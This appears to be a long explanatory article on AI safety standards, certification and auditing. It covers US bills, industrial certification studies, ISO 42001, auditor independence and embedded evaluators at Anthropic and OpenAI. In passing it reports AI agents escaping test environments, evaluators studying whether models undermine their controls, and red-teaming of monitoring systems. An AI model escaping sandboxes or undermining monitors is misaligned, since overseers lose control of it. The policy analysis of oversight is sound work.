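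All this assumes the standard works. If it required only paperwork that prevented no harm, a developer in the second row would still spend $4 million to avoid $5 million in damages. Victims would lose their claims and get no extra safety. A safe harbour is therefore most dangerous when companies can write the standard that shields them from liability.

The European presumption is less likely to lead companies to do only what the standard requires. It covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and an authority can still prove that a product fails to meet them. But proving this takes time and expertise, so many companies may still treat the standard as all they need to do.

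### Three bills in Congress

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares.

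| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who sets the standard? | The government | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, through its approval process | No binding federal safety standard |
| Who tests? | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
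| Who can block a model? | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by refusing approval | The government, if a model is dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, while Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The FRONTIER Act revises a bill from July.

A law can require outside checks without setting a standard, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done. Each very large developer would have had its own safety framework, and the government would have licensed outside organisations to judge whether that framework was adequate. A separate auditor would have certified that the developer followed its framework. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for using the industry's specialists instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

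This would be stricter than SB 53, because an outsider would judge the framework's content. But two verifiers might disagree about what is adequate, and a developer that could choose between them would have reason to prefer the more lenient one. A developer could also lose ground to a rival whose verifier accepted less testing. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put the maximum penalty in that version at $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost $365 million, or about two days of Anthropic's revenue.

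The power to block a model matters much more to a developer than fines of that size. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Regulators would rarely need to investigate whether a developer had skipped approval, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. The Act would also put an existing practice into law. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that the administration approved a broad launch in July. Because this practice is informal, developers have no written standard to plan around, and the government could treat one company more leniently than another.

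Requiring approval before release doesn't by itself cover how a developer uses a model internally. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict even internal use in an emergency, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. A reckless developer could then no longer gain an advantage by using an untested model in its own research.

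The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require developers to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. In Gan's model, a standard that required more safety work but did not limit speed lost part of its benefit. A limit on pace would address that problem if CAISI could tell whether companies were complying.

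None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. As of July, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. That would have put a ceiling on lawmakers rather than companies. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

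The SAFE AI Act could also encourage developers to do more than its standard requires. It would make them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a developer that met the standard would still have a financial reason to prevent further harm. That reason would disappear if Congress later added a safe harbour for developers that comply. Although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, a careful developer would still have to compete with rivals that did not have to match its precautions.

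## Do certified firms behave better?

Until such a law takes effect, a careful AI developer has to rely mainly on standards that its rivals follow by choice. Other industries introduced voluntary standards decades ago, and researchers have compared the firms that adopted them with those that did not.

Suppose certified factories have half as many accidents as others. Certification may have made them safer, which researchers call a treatment effect. Or safe factories may simply be more likely to apply, which is called a selection effect. Selection can also work the other way, if the worst firms join to improve their image. Researchers who ignore selection may credit a standard with good conduct it did not cause, or blame it for bad conduct that began earlier.

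### Chemical companies without outside checks

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careless company's accident also hurt careful ones. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade group, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

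The programme listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, but set no target for how much cleaner a plant had to become. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

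King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The data came from the toxic emissions reports that US law requires. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below what they estimated was normal for its size and branch of the industry.

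In 1990, Responsible Care members polluted more than comparable non-members, and over the next six years they improved more slowly. To control for lasting differences between firms, King and Lenox then tested whether a firm's rate of improvement changed when it joined or left. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left after 1990, so the test relied on little data. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care made its members cleaner, but only weak evidence that it made them worse.

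The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on companies joining Responsible Care with all their plants at once. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining the programme takes Dow less extra work, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to become a member too. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise affect the Louisiana plant's emissions. Researchers can therefore use differences in membership that result from pressure on a firm's other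 plants to estimate the effect of membership on emissions. The estimate would be biased if Dow also used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The size of the increase is uncertain. In an earlier draft that covered 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found no average reduction, but only some of their calculations showed an increase, of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee.

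A programme like this can make pollution worse by protecting its members from criticism. King and Lenox compare it to a smoke screen, because members look alike to outsiders and can say after an accident that they followed accepted practice. Members then have less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

The results for accidents were better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that Responsible Care reduced accidents. The programme may have helped with accidents but not toxic emissions because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and can kill its staff, whereas emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Since 2005, Responsible Care has required every member to obtain outside certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

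### An environmental standard with outside audits

ISO 14001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. To be certified, a factory reviews its environmental practices, adopts a plan, decides who is responsible for what and prepares to correct problems. An outside auditor then checks the system every year. The factory does not have to show that it pollutes less or breaks the law less often.

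Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 US facilities, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of clean air rules. Because facilities that seek certificates may differ from those that don't, they first estimated how likely each facility was to seek one, using factors such as its size, emissions, compliance record in 1995 and 1996, and how often inspectors visited. They then used these estimates to correct the comparison between certified and uncertified facilities.

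Potoski and Prakash conclude that certification reduced the time facilities spent in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. Most of this effect comes from their correction for which facilities chose to certify. Without it, certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of only four days a year. If the correction is right, ISO 14001 attracted facilities that would otherwise have done worse than average, spending about 19% of the time in breach.

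The correction relies partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its legal record only by making it more or less likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that US clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than amounts of pollution. They also got similar results with several other statistical methods.

A facility can obey the rules without polluting less. Potoski and Prakash's second paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), found that certified facilities' environmental performance improved too, but other researchers have found mixed results.

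Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care because outside auditors made it harder for firms to join without changing their behaviour. They have no direct evidence for this, and the two programmes differed in other ways. Audits help only if auditors are willing to report what they find.

### Fewer injuries at work

OHSAS 18001 was a management-system standard for workplace health and safety and the basis for today's ISO 45001. LRQA's *The Future in Focus* explains that certification does not require a firm to reach any particular level of safety.

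In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to *Prioritizing people*, a publication by BSI, which sells such certificates.

Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces that sought a certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and that certification reduced them further. To measure this further reduction, they matched each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones and compared how the two groups changed over time. Suppose both groups start with 10 cases a year, and the certified group falls to 7 while the other falls to 8.75. The estimated effect of certification is the difference of 1.75 cases, a 20% reduction from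 8.75.

The real estimate was also 20%, and 24% for cases serious enough that the employer moved the worker to another job or restricted their duties. Matching makes the groups alike only in what researchers can observe, so it cannot rule out that a new, safety-minded manager sought the certificate and also reduced injuries in other ways.

Certification may even have paid for itself. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that 211 certified US manufacturers improved in safety, sales growth, productivity and profit. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and where steps were more tightly linked, so that a fault could spread quickly.

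Certification and membership mostly seem to have reduced harm that costs the company money. Employers lose working time when staff are injured, and factories that break clean air rules risk fines. Responsible Care did worst on pollution, much of which members could legally emit even though it harmed other people. A handful of studies cannot prove that this was the reason, particularly as the ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001 certificates also involved outside auditors, which may explain their better results. But if the same holds for AI, a voluntary standard would do more to prevent a chatbot from giving customers wrong answers than to prevent a catastrophe that mainly harms strangers.

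### How a certificate can help without changing anyone

Even if certification doesn't change how firms behave, it can help careful firms by letting buyers identify them. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a careful developer's model and 60 for a reckless one's, but cannot tell them apart. If half of all developers are careful, buyers pay 80 for either. Suppose also that a certificate costs the careful developer 10, because that developer already does most of what the standard requires. Whether the certificate lets buyers tell the two apart depends on how much it costs the reckless developer.

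| | No certificate | Costs the reckless developer 45 | Costs the reckless developer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets certified? | Nobody | The careful developer | Both |
| Careful developer's price, minus the cost of the certificate | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Reckless developer's price, minus the cost of the certificate | 80 | 60 | 65 |

If certification costs the reckless developer 45, it doesn't get certified, because a certificate would raise its price by only 40. Neither developer has changed its conduct, but the careful one earns 10 more than before and the reckless one earns 20 less. If certification costs the reckless developer 15, both get certified, and buyers still can't tell them apart. The careful developer then earns 10 less than it would without the certificate.

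A useful certificate has to be much harder for a reckless firm to get than for a careful one. OHSAS 18001 seems to have met this condition, since safer workplaces were more likely to seek it. Responsible Care did not meet it. The firms that joined were dirtier than their peers, so a customer who took membership as a sign of cleanliness would have done worse than one who chose at random.

Making a developer's conduct visible also helps only if someone acts on the information. Buyers may ignore a certificate showing that a developer protects outsiders, but an insurer or a court might take it into account.

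### Stars for safer cars

European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes a star rating for each, rather than just a pass or fail. It can buy and test a car without the maker's consent, so a maker cannot hide a dangerous car by refusing to take part.

Every car in Euro NCAP's first results, published in 1997, was legal to sell. The Rover 100 earned one star, its sales fell, and Rover stopped making it within a year. Carmakers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four a few months later, and in 2001 Renault's Laguna became the first car to earn five.

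Euro NCAP's star ratings let Volvo advertise its lead and gave its rivals a reason to catch up. If the test had only had a pass mark, Volvo would have gained nothing by exceeding it. Euro NCAP has also made its tests harder over the years. Fiat's Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when it was one of the oldest designs on sale.

Euro NCAP's stars corresponded to real differences in safety. In *How do Euro NCAP results correlate with real-life injury risks?* (2002), Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared cars that had collided with each other in Sweden. Cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating, measured by serious and fatal injuries.

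Carmakers were much slower to protect pedestrians, who do not choose the car that hits them. Euro NCAP at first rated pedestrian protection separately, and buyers could ignore that rating. In 2009 it merged this into an overall rating, so a car that protected pedestrians poorly could no longer earn five stars. Buyers who cared only about their own safety then rewarded carmakers for protecting pedestrians too.

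An AI rating could likewise combine how reliable a model is with how well its developer prevents misuse. The developer would then have a commercial reason to work on both, unless customers could easily find the reliability score by itself.

### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

AI developers can so far earn a certificate, but not a star rating. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. CEPA, a European policy think tank, says the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. In practice, a company might keep a list of its AI systems, record who approved each release and why, and plan what to do after an incident. Private certifiers, not ISO, carry out the audits, and another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for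 them since 2025.

CEPA lists Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders. Meta and xAI are not on its list.

Each certificate has a scope, meaning the products or activities that the auditor examined. Microsoft says its certificate covers Security Copilot and the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry, including OpenAI's. IBM's covers its Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Drives Shift to Formal AI Governance* (2026) reports that AWS announced certification for four services in 2024, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. CEPA says only that Google's certificate covers parts of its AI operations.

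Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January of that year. A US board that checks certifiers' competence had accredited the certifier, Schellman. Neither the announcement nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) lists the products or stages of development that the certificate covers, so a reader cannot tell from these two sources whether an auditor looked at how Anthropic trains and tests unreleased models.

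It is harder to tell whether OpenAI is certified to ISO 42001. OpenAI writes on its security page that it "maintains" an ISO 42001 management system for its consumer and business products and models, but a company can do that without a certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, and its *Trust Portal* both list other ISO standards, on information security and privacy, but not ISO 42001.

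### Can the certificate identify a careful developer?

For a frontier developer, ISO 42001 certification is close to the case in the last column of the table above. A reckless developer can assign responsibilities, write risk assessments and keep minutes almost as cheaply as a careful one. The expense also wouldn't deter a company with revenue as high as Anthropic's.

The standard also does not specify how much a developer must give up for safety. Two certified companies could respond to the same worrying test result in opposite ways and both document their decisions properly, as could two companies under the EU's code of practice.

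Companies with similar certificates have also behaved differently recently. CEPA's list includes Anthropic, which chose to delay a model, and OpenAI, which paused training after its agents escaped from test environments. The escapes do not prove that OpenAI's management system fell short of the standard, since a company can follow sound procedures and still misjudge a new risk. But a customer could not have predicted these events from the list alone.

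The certificate is more informative about smaller companies. A bank choosing among 50 suppliers of AI software may know nothing about how most of them work, and a certificate at least shows that an outside auditor has examined a supplier's procedures. However, CEPA warns that small suppliers may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, so a careful supplier may lack a certificate because it can't afford one.

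Researchers may eventually be able to compare injury or error rates at hundreds of certified and uncertified AI suppliers, as Viswanathan and colleagues did for workplaces. They could not do the same for frontier developers, because there are too few of them, most of the best-known ones are already on CEPA's list, and the catastrophes that matter most are too rare for their rates to be compared.

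## Can the checkers be trusted?

Without accident rates to compare, outsiders have to rely on people who have looked inside a frontier developer to judge it. These people help enforce a standard only if they find breaches and report them. In the earlier compliance example, where certification was worth 2, a firm did better by complying once the chance of detection reached 0.25. If an inspector finds 80% of breaches but reports only a quarter of those, the chance is 0.2 and the firm cheats. If the inspector reported half of them, the chance would be 0.4 and the firm would comply.

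### Who checks, and who pays?

Conformity assessment ranges from a company's own declaration to supervision by the state.

| Check | Who carries it out? | Who usually pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The company | The company |
| Customer testing | A buyer, or a laboratory it hires | The buyer |
| Certification | An outside certifier | The company that wants the certificate |
| Accreditation | A body that examines certifiers and laboratories | The certifiers and laboratories, through fees |
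| Public supervision | A government authority | Mostly taxpayers |

Self-declaration costs little, and it can work well if the company wants to find its own faults. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess software that reads emotions from faces for an interactive film. The data lacked the details needed to test whether the software worked equally well for people of different ages and races, so they adapted better data and built a more accurate version. But they had time to cover only two of the catalogue's six topics. A company that assesses itself decides how thorough to be, and a company racing its competitors has reason to stop early.

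A buyer wants an honest result, but only about faults that affect that buyer. Customer testing is also wasteful if 50 banks each pay for the same test. Certification avoids this repetition because one certifier does the test and every buyer can rely on the result. However, the certifier's client is the company it examines, which can switch to another certifier.

Accreditation is meant to keep certifiers honest despite this. An accreditation body checks a certifier's competence and impartiality, and can withdraw its approval. Each EU country has a single, non-profit accreditation body, and certifiers normally have to use the one in their own country, so they can't look for a lenient one. In the United States, several private accreditation bodies compete. Public authorities can also test products themselves and order them off the market, but they only have enough staff to examine a small share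 of what is on sale.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its right to audit.

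But auditors and factories admitted that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Properly measuring a textile plant's emissions cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants for two years. They left about half under the old rules and made four changes for the rest, which they picked at random:

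- **Choice:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- **Pay:** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Rechecking:** Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Reward for accuracy:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

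The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules, to check the audits there. They found that 29% of those audits wrongly reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, perhaps because much lower ones would have looked suspicious. Under the new system, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

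In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants where they had no client to please, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely plants differ). If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about 42nd cleanest out of 100. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

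The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If higher pay were the only change, auditors could keep the extra money and still take bribes. If rechecks by colleges were the only change, plants would still prefer to hire lenient auditors. And if auditors were assigned at random but paid the usual fee of about 24,000 rupees, they couldn't afford to take all the measurements. The full package raised the fee by 21,000 rupees (roughly $400) per audit, not counting the cost of the rechecks.

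### Does competition keep checkers honest?

Letting customers switch checkers can make the checkers worse, because a customer may want a favourable result rather than an accurate one. The same freedom gives restaurants a reason to improve, because unhappy customers can eat elsewhere.

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed more than 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Drivers gain from finding a lenient garage because they must pay for repairs if their car fails, while other people breathe most of the fumes. Bennett and colleagues found that new garages used leniency to win customers, at least where the rules limited what they could charge.

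The pass rates alone could partly reflect cleaner cars in areas with many garages. The loss of customers whose cars failed is more direct evidence of the pressure on garages.

Competition can have the opposite effect if people notice which checkers are strict. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Lévy, 2013) models a market where buyers know a certifier's reputation for accuracy and the certifier earns most when that reputation is middling. Sellers of good products want an accurate certifier, while sellers of bad products want one accurate enough to attract good sellers without exposing the bad ones. A certifier may therefore lower its accuracy to attract bad sellers, even if every client pays in advance a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

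If each seller can use only one certifier, competition makes each certifier more accurate. Good sellers go to the more accurate one, and bad sellers have to follow to be mistaken for good ones. But if sellers can collect several certificates, competition makes each certifier less accurate. Competition didn't push the New York garages to be accurate, because a pass from a lenient garage was worth as much to the driver as a pass from a strict one.

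### Shopping for a sympathetic certifier

"Forum shopping" originally meant choosing the court most likely to rule in one's favour. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, asked which certifier a company will choose when some are more sympathetic than others. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval persuades more people.

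Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out the model in a simple form. Applied to an AI developer, it says that a user who adopts a model gets a benefit of a + b + c:

- a is what everyone already knows about the model's worth.
- b is hidden quality, which only the certifier can discover.
- c is any concession the developer makes to users, such as a lower price.

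The certifier approves the model if a + b + c + απ is at least 0, where π is the developer's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives to it. A certifier with α = 0 cares only about users, and one with a higher α is more sympathetic to the developer. Users know α, and they adopt an approved model only if a + c, plus the average b of all the models this certifier would approve, is at least 0. The developer therefore looks for the most sympathetic certifier that users will still believe.

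Suppose that b is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a is −0.25 and the developer makes no concessions. Without a certificate, users expect a loss of 0.25 and stay away. A sympathetic certifier that approves every model with b above −0.5 will approve 75% of models. Their average b is 0.25, which is just enough to persuade users. A certifier that cared only about users would require a b of at least 0.25 and approve 37.5%, so half of the models that the sympathetic certifier approves leave their users worse off.

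| What users already know (a) | Share approved by the most sympathetic believable certifier | Share approved by a certifier that cares only about users |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| −0.25 | 75% | 37.5% |
| −0.5 | 50% | 25% |

A developer with a weaker reputation has to choose a stricter certifier and, in the full model, make larger concessions.

Chiao and colleagues compared the model with the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies. Bodies that favoured the owners of a technology demanded fewer concessions from them, such as on patent licences. The pattern was clearer where owners had many bodies to choose from. These bodies mostly wrote technical standards for information and communications technology, so this is only indirect evidence about safety auditors.

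If AI developers can choose their auditors, the model predicts that they will pick one just strict enough to convince the people they need to persuade. An obvious sham would convince nobody. The most trusted developers may then have the most lenient auditors. Worse, the customers in the model consider only their own benefit. If they are already eager to buy and the danger falls on strangers, the developer hardly needs to persuade them that its AI is safe for others. A strict auditor is then worth hiring only if a regulator, insurer or court demands one.

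This also matters for the bills in Congress that would rely on independent verification organisations. If a developer could choose its verifier, the government's licensing conditions, rather than customers' scepticism, would limit how lenient verifiers could be.

In Lerner and Tirole's model, government regulation can't improve on private choices when a product is mildly attractive, and partial regulation does harm when the product is more attractive. But a certifier in this model weighs only the interests of users and the seller, so the result does not settle what to do about harm to outsiders.

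### An outsider who saw too little

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone gel instead of the medical gel in its approved design. European law required a notified body, the kind of outside assessor that the AI Act also uses, to approve PIP's design documents and quality system. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

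TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so staff had time to hide the cheap gel and tidy the records. The certifier never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying far too little of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

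PIP could mislead its certifier without bribing it, because PIP controlled what the certifier saw. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that such a certifier, known as a notified body, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, although it did have to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since required surprise visits to the makers of such devices at least once every five years. An AI developer could mislead an auditor of its management system in much the same way, by describing one training process in its documents and using another.

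### Insiders who had too little independence

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of Boeing's own employees to do much of the work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them, and their managers can affect their careers.

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing later expanded MCAS's power, letting it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and let it act on data from a single sensor. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about this expansion, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing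 346 people in total.

The US House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known about safety concerns and not passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the employees who responded had felt undue pressure. Congress then gave the FAA a say in which employees Boeing appoints to this work and introduced penalties for pressuring them.

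An AI evaluator needs both independence and access. TÜV Rheinland was a separate company but saw very little. Boeing's employees had much more access, but they depended on Boeing.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's own controls, such as whether it monitors every model in use. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies.

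Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

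METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can still remove. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, which went beyond the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

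Even so, access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In separate work, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

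Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would generally have a conflict of interest. METR had also explained, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

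METR relies mainly on donations, but Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said that money from a common pool or the government would be better, but that neither source existed yet.

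### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about internal-only models. That restriction is a serious gap if Apollo Research is right that some of the worst dangers arise before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee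 of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it accepts no payment from OpenAI.

Apollo Research has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, don't let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

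Limits on assessors' contact with employees may discourage an employee who wants to report a problem. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

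Goodfire is closer to a contractor. It will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### How the AI checks compare with Gujarat

Certifiers of AI management systems work under more settled rules than these evaluators do. Under the general standard for certifiers, they can't approve a management system they helped design. For those who certify companies to ISO 42001, ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements about AI, such as what auditors must know and how long an audit should take. But the company still chooses and pays its certifier, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

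| | Gujarat reform | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | ISO 42001 certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI | The company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | Mainly METR's donors | Varies; Transluce takes no fee | The company |
| What can the checker see? | Emissions and equipment, on scheduled visits | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models and records, and sometimes staff | Records and staff within the certificate's scope |
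| Who sees the findings? | The plant and the regulator | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions | The company; the public sees the certificate |
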